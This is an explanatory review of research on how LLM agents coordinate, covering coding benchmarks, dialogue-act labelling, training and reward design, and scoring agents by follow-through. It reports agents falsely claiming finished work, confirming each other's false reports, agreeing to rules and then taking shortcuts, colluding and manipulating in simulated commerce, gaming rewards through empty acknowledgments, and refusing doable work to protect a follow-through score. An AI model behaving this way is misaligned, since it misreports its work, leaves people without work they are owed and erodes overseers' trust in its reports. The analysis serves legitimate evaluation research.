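In another run, an agent trying to resolve a conflict asked its partner, "Which approach would you prefer?" The partner never answered, and the two carried on with different assumptions. The partner had received the question, because the software puts every message into the recipient's next input. This failure is much easier to find than the broken promise, because a coded transcript would show a question with no answer linked to it.

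In a third case, an agent kept its promise but ignored its teammate's request, a failure that a measure of kept promises would not detect. The teammate had warned it not to include a certain piece of code, because that would cause a conflict. The agent replied that it would add the complete section, including that piece, and did so. Its version was wrong and ended up in the merged code.

### The kettle that nobody moved

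A false report can do more damage once a teammate confirms it. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) describes a four-legged robot and a humanoid doing household jobs in simulated homes. Each had seen only part of the house, and only the humanoid could clean, fill or switch on objects. The agents tagged their messages as plans, status reports, confirmations, corrections or reports of being blocked.

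Agents completed fewer tasks when they could talk to each other. Those running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, completed 70.6 percent of tasks without messages, 52.9 percent when sending a message took the place of an action, and 41.2 percent when they could send messages without giving up an action. The two other models tested, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, also did worse with dialogue.

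The paper's statistics need some caution. It reports 80 tasks for the Sonnet comparison, but no whole number of tasks out of 80 gives a success rate of 70.6 percent. All of Sonnet's reported success rates would fit 51 tasks. Mistral Large's success rate dropped by five percentage points, or a net four tasks out of 80, which is too few to reach the reported significance level.

Dialogue also greatly reduced what the paper calls conflict, where both agents choose the same action on the same object at once. Silent Sonnet agents did this in 94 percent of their joint decisions. They also had the best success rate, so most of this duplication can't have done much harm.

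When sending messages carried no penalty, the agents sent about 13 per task instead of four, and the content got worse. They repeated nearly identical status reports and confirmed each other's confirmations. Their status reports mentioned things the partner hadn't seen much less often than chance would predict, whereas before they had done so at about the chance rate. The repeated reports would have improved the pair's anticipation ratio.

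In one task, the agents had to carry a kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway and then place them all on a chair in the dining room. The robot began by falsely reporting that the kettle was already in the entryway. The humanoid, which had just failed to find the kettle, confirmed the report. The robot then admitted that it didn't know where the kettle was, but the humanoid insisted that this part of the job was done, and the robot accepted this. Much later, the humanoid reported fetching the kettle from the entryway and placing it on a chair, although the simulated house contained no electric kettle during the run. The talking pair completed none of the task, while silent agents had completed 83 percent of it.

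The agents' only true reports were that they had not found things, and they persuaded each other to abandon those reports. The humanoid's confirmation showed only that it had received a sentence, and was not evidence that it had seen a kettle. Yet from the tags alone, the pair appears to report its progress, admit problems, correct errors and confirm what it hears.

### Four ways for a conversation to fail

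Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, looked for the stage at which such conversations go wrong. They used 32 kinds of puzzle, split each puzzle in two, and gave the halves to two copies of the same model, which had to solve it by exchanging messages. Neither copy could find the answer from its own half. The "tax" is the score of one agent with the whole puzzle minus the score of the pair. Of the 11 models tested, the weakest lost roughly half their solo score. Stronger models lost less, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better in pairs than alone on constraint-satisfaction puzzles.

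A language model checked each conversation for four things. "Grounding" here refers only to whether a claim has a basis in either half of the puzzle, which is narrower than its meaning in Clark's theory.

| Stage | What a successful pair does | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Makes only claims that one of the halves supports | An agent mixed up rows and columns and reported walls that weren't there, and its partner never challenged the list |
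| Querying | Asks the partner for specific facts | Two agents took turns announcing clues, never asked for one, and got 1 of 12 answers right |
| Integration | Writes out the combined facts before deciding | A pair agreed on the first move through a maze and then stopped |
| Re-derivation | Has the receiver rework the answer before accepting it | An agent proposed a route and ended the conversation in the same message |

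Two-thirds of failed conversations had at least two of these faults. The model's judgments agreed substantially with those of human experts on the first three stages (kappas of 0.67 to 0.73) but less on re-derivation (0.51).

Successful pairs were more likely to ask questions, whereas in CooperBench the runs without conflicts had fewer questions per plan. This difference is probably due to the tasks. In a split puzzle, each agent lacks facts that its partner has, and can get them directly by asking. A coding agent can build its feature without asking anything, so when it does ask, it may already have noticed a problem.

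Adding an instruction for each stage to the prompt closed about 38 percent of the gap between pairs and single agents. When the researchers left out the instruction to rework the answer, the figure fell to about 10 percent. Leaving out the instruction to combine the facts made almost no difference. The margins of error are wide, at around 14 points either way. The calculation also keeps the single agent's score fixed, although similar instructions might have raised that score too. Still, the result fits the kettle case. An agent's agreement is worth more if the agent has checked the claim for itself, and a label for acceptance doesn't record whether it has.

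### Scores for newer models

The original CooperBench results are for models from 2025, and several groups have since tested newer ones. In May 2026, CooperBench (2026) published a rerun with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Two agents working as equals solved 51 percent of the tasks and one agent working alone solved 56 percent, a much smaller gap than in January. The agents in the rerun could also fetch each other's code through a shared repository, so the newer model may not be the only reason the gap shrank.

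Sharing code may have helped the agents more than the May report suggests. In 32 percent of pairs, both agents submitted identical code, which the report treats as a failure in which the agents copy each other until one feature is lost. Another 13 percent of pairs produced code that merged cleanly. In the 56 percent whose code conflicted, the evaluation used only the first agent's work, which normally lacked the second feature. The 51 percent pass rate is therefore hard to reach unless many of the identical copies contained both features.

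A team with a lead had a still higher success rate, 61 percent. The agents shared a task list and a scratchpad, and the lead combined their work. Without the team's coordination protocol, the success rate was 62 percent. Dropping the protocol also saved time, because the lead had been spending turns repeatedly asking its teammate to mark items as done, which didn't improve the code.

*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) reports a much larger gap for Claude Opus 4.6. One agent solved 26 of 47 tasks, and two equal agents solved 13. The paper's system, also called Relic, turns lessons from past failures into rules that the software enforces. It solved 28, but a lead of two tasks over the single agent could easily be chance. Du and colleagues also excluded 183 of CooperBench's 652 tasks as broken. If nobody can solve those tasks, the highest possible score on the full benchmark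 is 72 percent, and all the percentages above understate what the models can do.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder test, ParallACT, in November. It represents two developers who each give an agent a job in the same codebase, perhaps without knowing about each other. In the 85 "contradictory" tasks, the two jobs require incompatible changes to the same code unless somebody finds a design that allows for both. In the 70 "complementary" tasks, the two agents' code has to fit together, for example by using the same names and data formats. The researchers kept only tasks where simple shortcuts failed, so the scores don't measure how often agents would clash in ordinary work.

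The table dates each score by its publication. "Equals" are agents that work at the same time and can exchange messages.

| Published | Model | Test | One agent | Two equals | Another arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | GPT-5 | CooperBench, 652 tasks | 48% | 28% | – |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | CooperBench, about 650 tasks | 56% | 51%, with shared code | 61%, with a lead |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | CooperBench, 47 tasks | 55% | 28% | 60%, with enforced rules |
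| November 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | ParallACT, 50 contradictory tasks | 62% | At most 32% | 54%, taking turns |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | ParallACT, 35 complementary tasks | 86% | At most 77% | 77%, taking turns |

Newer models are clearly better at the coding, but it is less clear that they are better at coordinating, because the small gap for GPT-5.5 was measured in a setup where agents could see each other's work. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

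When agents took turns, the second agent started from the first agent's finished code. On the contradictory tasks, Opus 4.8 succeeded 54 percent of the time when agents took turns, compared with 16 percent when they didn't know about each other, at about the same cost. Three smaller open-weight models showed the same pattern. Finished code leaves little room for misunderstanding, but Mediratta and colleagues point out that taking turns becomes impractical when hundreds of agents share a codebase.

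CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026), a set of small experiments from June, tested GPT-5.5 agents that took turns. The first agent left a runnable test of its own feature, and the second had to keep that test passing. On one set of 14 tasks, this raised the number of successes from five to eight, but the researchers had chosen the remedy after studying failures in that same set. On two other sets, successes fell by one task each. Across all three sets, the agents succeeded on 20 of 38 tasks with the tests and 19 without them.

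### Agreements that didn't hold

Mediratta and colleagues also studied what the Opus 4.8 agents wrote to each other, and their findings differ from the CooperBench ones. In the contradictory tasks, 88 percent of conversations dealt with the code in dispute, and 59 percent reached a concrete agreement on names, formats or who would edit what. Yet the agents solved no more than 32 percent of those tasks under any ordinary messaging arrangement.

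One problem was that recipients left about a third of messages unread and read only 21 to 23 percent before making their first edit. In ParallACT, agents have to check for messages themselves, whereas CooperBench adds messages directly to the recipient's input. The messaging software therefore caused some of this failure, and developers could probably fix that part without changing the model.

Some pairs agreed on a correct design and still failed. Sometimes an agent caused a conflict by changing the style of the text, such as the order of some lines. Other times, both agents avoided the disputed code, or each left the merging to its partner, as Ana and Ben might have done with the bypass. Mediratta and colleagues found that agents often tried to keep their commitments but failed. A low follow-through rate could therefore reflect badly specified agreements rather than ignored ones.

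Agents seem to do better when they name one of them the owner of disputed code. In one condition, the researchers gave each agent its partner's instructions and told the two to solve both problems together. In the contradictory tasks, 85 percent of these pairs named an owner, and conflicts fell from 67 to 18 percent of runs. Runs with an owner succeeded 61 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for those without. Agents may choose an owner more readily on easier tasks, so the difference could overstate the benefit. In 15 percent of conversations, one agent did both jobs while the other withdrew.

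Teammates are more likely to notice a broken promise when they can see the work. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, November 2026), four agents running on GPT-5.4 mini cooked soup together in a video game. In some games one of them, the "Reneger", agreed to jobs in the chat and then sometimes did something else. Teammates directed a correction at it in 90 percent of those games, and in 61 percent a single message both corrected it and described what had gone wrong. In nearly half of the corrections, a teammate took over the job. But when the researchers told agents to identify whoever was causing a problem, teams with no troublemaker did 37.5 percent worse.

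### What this means for teams with people

None of these tests included people. Khatua and colleagues contrast their result with human teams, which they say usually benefit from extra members, but they didn't test human pairs on the tasks. Two programmers who could message each other but not see each other's code might also produce many conflicts.

The comparison with a single agent also matters less for teams of people and agents. It shows that splitting a job between two agents is a bad idea if one could do all of it. People usually join a team because they know something the agent doesn't, or because the decision is theirs to make, so handing the whole job to the agent isn't an option.

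False reports of finished work are the finding most likely to carry over to teams that include people. If an agent says it has written code that doesn't exist, a person who can't see the code is no more able to find out than another agent. People might ask more questions, but the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues suggests that they can't be relied on to.

The findings about planning and ownership are less certain to transfer to teams that include people. Agents can easily exchange 3,000 words about line numbers, while a person might skim the first message and reply "okay". None of these tests shows how an agent would interpret such a reply.

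Researchers could find out by replacing one agent with a programmer, keeping the tasks, messages and tests the same, and by also having pairs of programmers do the tasks. ParallACT suits this well because its tasks assume two developers who want different things from one codebase.

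## Training agents on labelled team dialogue

The coding agents got their advice on teamwork from a prompt. Developers can also train the model itself on conversations labelled with dialogue acts.

### Four uses for a label

Suppose a developer wants an agent to take Ben's place among the valves and has labelled transcripts of Ben talking with Ana.

The developer could use the labels to train the model to predict both Ben's next words and the act they perform. Training reduces a combined error, *L* = *L*(words) + λ*L*(act), where λ sets how much the act counts. The aim is for the model to learn to tell an "okay" that accepts from one that only acknowledges. *A Task-oriented Dialog Model with Task-progressive and Policy-aware Pre-training* (2023) uses a variant of this, training a model to represent turns more similarly when they share an act than when they don't.

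The label can also serve as a plan that the agent chooses before the words:

*p*(act, words | history) = *p*(act | history) × *p*(words | act, history)

This equation holds for any model, so splitting the choice in two adds no information, but it lets a developer inspect the plan, rule out some acts, or train the first step separately. The second step seems to work well. *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026) found that fine-tuned models write sentences that fit the act they are given.

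An agent's message can be ambiguous even when its plan is clear. Suppose Ana says "Close valve four", and the agent plans to commit with probability 0.7 and merely to acknowledge with probability 0.3. It says "Okay" 40 percent of the time when committing and 80 percent of the time when acknowledging. The probability that it commits and says "Okay" is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, and the probability that it merely acknowledges and says "Okay" is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. When Ana hears "Okay", the chance that the agent has committed is therefore 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.24), or about 54 percent. The agent's log would record which act it meant, but Ana can't see it. The developer could fix this by making the agent name the action whenever it commits.

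In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and repeats those that earn a reward. Dialogue acts can serve as these actions. The agent might choose between asking, reporting, committing and working silently, and gradually favour whichever acts lead to closed valves. Trying out a dozen acts is much quicker than trying out every possible sentence. But an agent can't learn to refuse if its list has no act for refusing.

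Finally, the labels can be used to reward the agent for performing certain acts as well as for finishing the task, but this is the easiest use to get wrong.

### Household chores and Minecraft buildings

Two studies from 2022, before language models could do most of this work, show what small models gained from dialogue-act labels. In *Dialog Acts for Task-Driven Embodied Agents*, Gella, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) labelled more than 3,000 typed conversations in which one person told another, playing a robot, how to do chores in a simulated home. The 18 acts they labelled include giving an instruction, asking where an object is and reporting a failure. Two annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.87 on a small sample. No label covers commitments, and the label for acknowledgments includes remarks such as "perfect", so a robot trained on these labels could not learn when to promise something.

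Gella and colleagues trained a model to predict the next dialogue act from the conversation so far. It was right 44 percent of the time from the words alone and 56 percent when it also had human labels for the earlier utterances. Always guessing "instruction" would have been right about 26 percent of the time. They suggest that accuracy is low partly because people anticipate what their partners need. Someone who has just asked for a sliced tomato may say where the knife is before the partner can ask. If so, this habit, which team researchers admire, makes human dialogue harder for a model to imitate.

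When the text given to a simulated robot also included the labels, its success rate at the chores rose from 10.5 to 12.2 percent in rooms it had seen in training but fell from 7.5 to 7.4 percent in new rooms. The gain depended on labels from people. A working robot would have to use an automatic tagger, and the best one in the study was about 88 percent accurate.

In a further test, a model wrote out a plan for the chore. The results are hard to interpret because those with act labels in one experiment are identical on all twelve measures to those without labels in another, so someone probably copied the wrong row. Gella and colleagues base their conclusion about where labels help on a comparison that includes that row.

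Shi, Feng and Lipani (2022), in *Learning to Execute Actions or Ask Clarification Questions*, used dialogues in which an architect describes a structure and a builder makes it from blocks in Minecraft. They sorted 4,904 builder utterances into eight types, then trained a model to choose at each point between building, asking for clarification and saying something else.

The model made the same choice as the human builder 80 percent of the time. People built at 75 percent of these points, so a model that always built would have scored nearly as well. The model recognised 104 of the 163 points where people asked for clarification, which an agent that always built would have missed. But it also chose to ask at about 205 points where people hadn't asked.

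When Shi and colleagues trained one model both to make this choice and to place the blocks, it chose correctly only 72 percent of the time. The score for block placement (F1) fell by nearly a fifth, from 35.0 to 28.4, though they call the drop slight.

### From human teams to robot teammates

Butchibabu applied the findings from the search for coloured blocks to artificial teammates by training a maximum entropy Markov model, which estimates the probability of each choice from the previous choice and the current situation. Agents used the model to decide whether to send a message about blocks the team still needed, send another status update, make a request or command, or say nothing.

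In a new experiment, each team had two people and two agents. Teams whose agents used the trained model did better than teams whose agents sent only status updates (p < .001). Among the fastest five teams, those with the trained model also did better than those whose agents sent only messages about needed blocks. The average completion time of teams with the trained model was statistically equivalent to that of the earlier all-human teams.

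This is encouraging, since few studies use a finding about human talk to build a working teammate. But only the agents with the trained model could send every kind of message, so the result doesn't show that they learned good timing. An agent that chose among the same messages at random would be a fairer comparison. The advantage over agents that talked only about needed blocks also applies to five teams picked for their speed.

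The US Army built its human-robot corpus to train a dialogue system directly. *SCOUT* (Lukin, Bonial and colleagues, 2024) describes 278 conversations in which 93 people explored a building by talking to what they believed was a robot. One hidden experimenter answered them and passed simplified instructions to a second, who drove the robot with a joystick.

The labels come from *Dialogue Structure Annotation Guidelines for Army Research Laboratory (ARL) Human‒Robot Dialogue Corpus* (Bonial, Traum and colleagues, 2019), and they separate kinds of acknowledgment unusually well. Different labels mark that the robot has understood, will try, will comply, is doing the job, has done it or can't do it. A general label covers an "okay" that could mean several of these.

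Software trained on data from the first two experiments chose the right response 61 to 75 percent of the time on conversations from the third. More than half of its errors would still have advanced the conversation, so at least 80 percent of its responses were usable.

### Do strong models still need labels?

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Clarify*, give the clearest evidence that the content of the labels matters. They trained a small language model to decide whether to answer a question or ask for clarification first. Each training example paired a good reply with a bad one that performed the wrong act. If the person in the original conversation had asked for clarification, the bad reply answered straight away.

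Training adjusts the model to reduce

−log σ( β log[π(good) / π₀(good)] − β log[π(bad) / π₀(bad)] )

where π is the probability that the model being trained gives a reply, π₀ is the probability before training, β sets the strength of the comparison, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The error shrinks as the good reply becomes more likely, relative to where it started, than the bad one.

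On questions about financial tables, with 50 training conversations, this method scored 82.2 for choosing the right act (an F1 that counts both acts equally), compared with 69.0 for ordinary training on the same conversations. When the researchers assigned the acts at random, it scored 63.2, which is worse than ordinary training. The method's advantage over ordinary training shrank from 13 points with 50 conversations to 4 with 100 and 3 with 250, so labels seem most useful when conversations are scarce.

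Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger model, scored between 81 and 86 on the same questions with only ten example conversations in its prompt.

Choosing the right act also did not guarantee a good result. On a task that involved writing database queries, the small trained model chose correctly between asking and answering 99.9 percent of the time, but only 52 percent of its queries gave the right result. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly less often, 79 percent of the time, but 70 percent of its queries gave the right result.

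Later work has moved towards rewarding behaviour without a full taxonomy. Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained a model to ask clarifying questions in simulated conversations about bookings. Their paper, *SpeakRL*, presents the method as an alternative to "rigid dialog acts". The model's success rate rose from 25.6 to 46.2 percent, slightly above the 44.1 percent of Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model without this training. The method still uses one label, since the model has to put special markers around each clarifying question so that a language-model judge can score it.

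*Frame of Reference* (2026) trained a model to write down what two speakers had established so that another model could answer questions about it later. A fixed template worked more reliably than letting the model invent its own format, which supports keeping some structure. The template recorded shared facts, not dialogue acts, so the result supports a taxonomy only indirectly.

An agent might learn more from labels for what people are thinking. *Humans' ALMANAC* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 25 recorded pairs in which a guide described a route and a follower drew it on a map. Participants labelled each of their 2,987 actions with what they thought the team's goal and their partner's intention were, and with what they themselves were doing, such as carrying out an agreed plan or repairing a mistake.

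Giving these labels to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 barely helped it predict what followers would do next. When the guide could see the drawing, the model's accuracy on the type of action rose from 56 to 58 percent, but the messages it predicted became much less similar to the real ones. Accuracy rose from 59 to 61 percent when the guide could not see the drawing. The labels may contain useful information that GPT-5.5 failed to use, but a developer would gain little from collecting them for this purpose.

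Fine-tuning on the labels gave mixed results. A small model, Qwen3-4B, became the best at predicting followers' views of the team's goal, with accuracies of 81 and 88 percent in the two conditions. But a larger model from the same family reached only 55 percent after the same training. The averages reported for the test data are consistent with only six sessions, so a few unusual pairs could have a large effect on the results.

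Training agents to make their partners feel understood may not improve how well they do the task together. In the map data, people more often felt aligned with their partner when the guide could see the drawing, but those pairs reproduced the route no more accurately (0.65, compared with 0.67 for the others).

Overall, explicit labels help small models that have few examples, but the evidence that they help strong models is weak. None of these experiments trained a leading 2026 model on the same conversations with and without act labels, a comparison that would settle the question. Developers may still want labels for strong models so they can see and control what an agent is about to do.

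### Treating a message as evidence

Groholski, Gu and Gopalan (2026), in *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue*, propose a way to use messages that doesn't require deciding whether "okay" is a promise. Their agent cooks with a partner in a simulated kitchen where new orders keep arriving. It keeps a probability for each possible division of the work and updates it from what the partner says and does:

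*P*(division | history) ∝ *P*(division) × the product, over all time steps, of *P*(actions | situation, division) × *P*(messages | division)

A language model supplies the last term by estimating how likely each message would be under each division.

Suppose Ana thinks it equally likely that Ben is handling the valve or the pump. He says "I'll get the valve", which has probability 0.6 if he is handling the valve and 0.1 if he is handling the pump. Her belief that he is handling the valve rises to 0.6 / 0.7, or 86 percent. Then he takes a step towards the pump, which has probability 0.2 if he is handling the valve and 0.7 if he is handling the pump. Her belief falls to 63 percent, and a second such step lowers it to 33 percent, so the two steps together outweigh what he said.

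Talking made little difference when the agents could see everything, because each could work out the other's job by watching. When their view was limited, agents that talked finished 18 time steps sooner on average than agents that didn't. The study also compared its agent with a plain language-model agent, which never completed a task, so beating it shows little. The whole test used two kitchen layouts, with six runs of each setup.

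The agent speaks when it is unsure who is doing what, so it may stay silent when joint intention theory would require it to notify its teammates. For example, if Ben followed this rule and found the valve's stem snapped, he might say nothing because he is certain that the valve is his job. Groholski and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may not account for what a partner already knows. The formula also doesn't track whether a speaker's earlier messages turned out to be true, though a developer could add this.

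### Copying people's habits

A model trained to imitate people learns how often they say things in a given situation, whether or not saying them helped. In the Minecraft study, if a builder guessed what the architect meant and got it wrong, building still counted as the right choice in the training data. An agent that copies the average rate at which people make requests might also not suit any player, because in the cooking game the link between requests and scores depended on the players' skill.

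One remedy is to imitate only successful teams, but this leaves less data, and the agent also copies things those teams did that didn't help them succeed. A better remedy is to judge each act by how the conversation turns out. Chen, Sun and colleagues had their model continue each conversation to its end with a simulated user, and rewarded it only if the final answer was good enough. Without this step, its score on answers that followed a clarifying question fell from 57.2 to 50.1.

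The people in the data may also have talked differently from the people who will use the agent. In the Army's fourth experiment, software trained on recordings of people talking to a hidden experimenter took over the experimenter's role. The software sent about twice as many messages as the experimenter had sent in the same number of earlier conversations, and the people giving instructions used fewer than half as many different words. Lukin and colleagues suspect that misunderstandings caused this and that people simplified their language to suit the software, which misrecognized about a quarter of the words.

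Developers can respond by collecting new conversations with the working agent and retraining it, though people may adapt to each new version. They should also keep the two speakers' acts separate. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (2026) labels user and agent acts separately because an acknowledgment serves a different purpose depending on who makes it. A user's "got it" probably means the agent's explanation worked, but when the agent says it, the user still has to check whether the agent understood.

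The samples are also narrow. The Army's participants all did one kind of search task, and the map study recruited its 50 participants through people who had already taken part. An agent trained on either could mistake an unfamiliar way of agreeing for hesitation. Both studies obtained consent, and the Army withholds recordings of voices and faces unless participants give extra permission. But it released its transcripts under a licence that allows any use, so participants can't control which products their words help to train. Valid consent would be harder to obtain in a workplace, where staff may not feel free to refuse their employer.

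### A reward for saying "got it"

Suppose an agent has 20 turns to close five valves. Closing a valve takes four turns and earns 3 points. Saying "got it" takes one turn and earns 1 point, because the developer wants the agent to acknowledge requests. The table compares three ways the agent could behave under three versions of the acknowledgment reward.

| Behaviour | Valves closed | Points if every "got it" counts | Points if one per request counts | Points if it counts only once the valve is closed |
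|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says "got it" once, then closes the valve | 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Works silently | 5 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Says "got it" for all 20 turns | 0 | 20 | 5 | 0 |

If every acknowledgment earns points, an agent can score highest by talking and doing no work. A larger reward for closing valves can correct this, but it has to be large enough for an agent that usually fails. If closing a valve takes four turns, and four turns of talk earn 4 points, a valve has to be worth more than 4 points to an agent that always succeeds. An untrained agent might succeed only one time in ten, so the valve would have to be worth more than 40 points before trying to close it earns more on average than talking. With a smaller reward, the agent may settle into talking before it is skilled enough to discover that closing valves earns more.

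Rewarding the agent once per request limits what it can earn from empty promises, but five of them still earn 5 points. Rewarding it only after someone has checked the valve removes that reward. The agent would then get nothing for honestly reporting that a stem has snapped, so the developer would need to reward true reports of failure too.

Real rewards can have similar gaps. The reward in *SpeakRL* gives the full format score only when the model produces both its reasoning and a clarifying question. Taken literally, this rewards asking more than correctly choosing not to ask. Acikgoz and colleagues report that conversations didn't get longer, which suggests that their agent did not learn to ask constantly. Rewarding the number of messages would be cruder still. In *AgentWorld* (2026), a test of agents working together on long tasks, the model that sent the most messages ranked third of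 four in success.

A developer could instead reward the agent for how the listener responds. *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (2026) does this with child-like language models, using labels for parents' acknowledgments and clarification requests to train the reward model. The speaker then can't earn points just by saying "okay". This works less well when the listener is another agent, since the two robots looking for a kettle readily confirmed each other's false reports.

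Another option is to reward agents only for finishing the task, so they gain nothing from talk alone. But success doesn't show which messages helped. *Frame of Reference* rewarded only correct final answers and found that this reward did not cleanly reflect how well the model had recorded the common ground.

If developers reward kept promises, they have to identify promises before knowing whether they were kept. In the Army guidelines, Bonial and colleagues let annotators use the outcome to label the hardest case, a simple "ok". Annotators can label it as a promise to comply if there is no reason to doubt it and the hidden experimenter then passes the command on. An "ok" that led to nothing would probably get the general label for acknowledgments. Nearly every "ok" labelled as a promise is therefore one that the speaker at least began to keep, so a penalty for broken promises would miss most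 of them.

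## Scoring an agent by what it says and then does

Annotators should label every message before the evaluator compares the labels with a record of what the agent did, so that outcomes don't influence the labels.

An agent scored only on what it says can do well just by agreeing. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), researchers asked agents how committed they were to following the rules, then put them under pressure to break them. A language model rated every answer as a strong or absolute commitment. The agents, which ran on three different models, still broke the rules in 2.9 to 6.2 percent of runs. Counting commitments would not have distinguished those runs from the ones in which the agents followed the rules.

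*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) reports a starker case with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. When told to open files one at a time, the model agreed in all ten sessions but took a shortcut in each. An annotator would rightly label those replies as acceptances.

### Five measures

A better score ties each act to a later event in the record.

- The follow-through rate is the number of commitments the agent kept, divided by the number that were checkable. A commitment is checkable if the record can show whether the agent did the job in time.
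- The share of status reports that are true compares each report with the state of the world when the agent made it.
- The share of requests answered in time counts refusals as answers, because a teammate who gets a prompt refusal can ask someone else.
- The share of acknowledgments followed by a matching change covers only those that called for a change, such as an "okay" to a correction.
- The share of messages that add nothing covers messages with no new fact, request or answer, and no evidence of understanding that the partner still needed. A read-back therefore adds something, although it repeats the instruction.

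### A quiet agent and a talkative one

Suppose an agent takes Ben's place at the pumping station for an hour. The evaluator has decided in advance that the agent has five minutes to keep any promise it makes without a deadline. The table lists the agent's commitments and status reports next to the station's own record.

| Time | Message | What the record shows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | I'll close valve four. | Closed at 10:04 | Kept |
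| 10:05 | Valve four is shut. | Shut | True |
| 10:08 | I'll open the bypass by 10:15. | Opened at 10:12 | Kept |
| 10:13 | The bypass is open. | Open | True |
| 10:18 | I'll close valve six by 10:30. | Still open at 10:30 | Broken |
| 10:20 | I'll keep an eye on the pump. | Nothing relevant | Not checkable |
| 10:25 | The main line is at six bar. | Six bar | True |
| 10:31 | Valve six is shut. | Open | False |
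| 10:40 | I'll start the spare pump by 10:45. | Started at 10:43 | Kept |
| 10:44 | The spare pump is running. | Running | True |
| 10:50 | Tank two is draining. | Level steady | False |

Four of the agent's five commitments are checkable, and it kept three of those four, so its follow-through rate is 75 percent. Four of its six status reports were true. The false report at 10:31 also hid the broken commitment.

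The agent's other nine messages were three questions and six acknowledgments. Four of the acknowledgments replied to corrections from Ana, and the agent carried out three of those corrections. Ana made ten requests, counting her questions, and the agent answered eight within the one-minute limit. Two of the agent's messages, a repeated question and a second "okay" to the same remark, added nothing.

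Now suppose a more talkative agent works through the same hour.

| | Quiet agent | Talkative agent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 20 | 50 |
| Commitments | 5 | 10 |
| Status reports | 6 | 15 |
| Acknowledgments | 6 | 22 |
| Questions | 3 | 3 |
| Follow-through rate | 3 of 4 (75%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| True status reports | 4 of 6 (67%) | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| Requests answered in time | 8 of 10 (80%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
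| Acknowledged corrections followed by a change | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Messages that add nothing | 2 of 20 (10%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |

The talkative agent kept no more promises than the quiet agent, and Ana could rely less on its "got it". It looks like the better teammate by counts alone, because it acknowledges, commits and reports more, and its anticipation ratio is 16.7 against 6.7. Of the five figures, it does better only on prompt answers, and a quick "will do" earns that credit whether or not the agent follows through. This is a reason to report the figures separately, since an average would let fast replies make up for a false report about a valve.

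An hour is too short to rank the two agents with any confidence. The 95 percent confidence interval for follow-through runs from about 30 to 95 percent for the quiet agent and from 14 to 69 percent for the talkative one. An evaluator would need about 25 checkable commitments from each agent to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap this large.

A high follow-through rate isn't always good, either, because an agent may be keeping its side of a price-fixing deal. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses and emailed each other. The agents made 31.5 percent of the transfers they promised in neutral emails, and 56.9 percent of those promised in emails containing false claims, manipulation, threats or collusion.

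### Finding the promises that can be checked

Dialogue-act labels are a poor starting point for finding checkable promises. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) define a commitment by who owes what to whom, under what condition, within what time, and what would release them. They built a detector for promises of later action and compared it with the "commissive" label in a collection of everyday conversations. On 300 utterances, agreement was low (kappa = 0.10). The detector picked out about 30 of the 150 commissives, partly because that label also covers declining an offer and doing something within the conversation. The detector also misses some real promises, which explains part of the mismatch.

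Agents sometimes make promises they can't keep, such as "I'll remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that runs only when the user writes. When four small open models had no tools and no description of their own limits, 45.9 percent of their replies to requests for later help either made an impossible promise or claimed an action that never happened. The figure for GPT-6.1 Sol was 4.4 percent, though that model also judged its own replies.

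Agents can also game a reward for follow-through by refusing work. Tang and colleagues gave the small models a scheduling tool and told them to use it or decline. Failures fell by 4.4 percentage points, but refusals of jobs the models could have done rose by 8.8. An evaluator should therefore report unnecessary refusals alongside the follow-through rate.

Promises are easier to check in software because agents can record them in a form that a program can read. In *AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three agents build a code library together and can't send each other free-form messages. Before writing a module, an agent records the names, inputs and outputs of the functions it will provide, so its teammates can start writing code that uses them straight away.

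When the agent submits the module, a program compares the code with the record without running the code. The program passes or fails each comparison, or abstains if it can't tell. If any comparison fails, the program returns the module, and the agent must either repair the code or revise the agreement. If the agent revises the agreement, the program notifies every agent that depends on that agreement and won't let them finish until they have read the new version. This enforces the duty to notify, which follows from joint intention theory.

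Abstaining is also a good approach for evaluators, who otherwise have to guess about promises like "I'll keep an eye on the pump". In runs with Claude Opus 4.6, the program rejected 16 percent of submissions. It checks only the code's structure, so a function with the right name and inputs can pass and still give wrong answers. It should catch a missing parameter like the one in CooperBench's broken promise, but it ignores default values, so it would have missed the wrong default in the Jinja task.

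Averaged over five models and three sets of tasks, hidden-test scores were 0.52 for teams using AECP, 0.47 for a single agent, and about 0.41 for teams with free-form messages. The checks may not account for all of the gain, because whenever an agent opens code, AECP also delivers the relevant findings that other agents have recorded.

Those results suggest that messages that add nothing are better identified by checking whether the recipient used them than by judging their wording. Xue and colleagues had a language model check this for each finding an agent sent, and it judged that recipients used 36 percent of them. The published percentages imply that recipients used about 45 percent of findings that came with a passing test and 15 percent of the others. Agents may attach tests to their more important findings, so the tests don't necessarily explain the difference.

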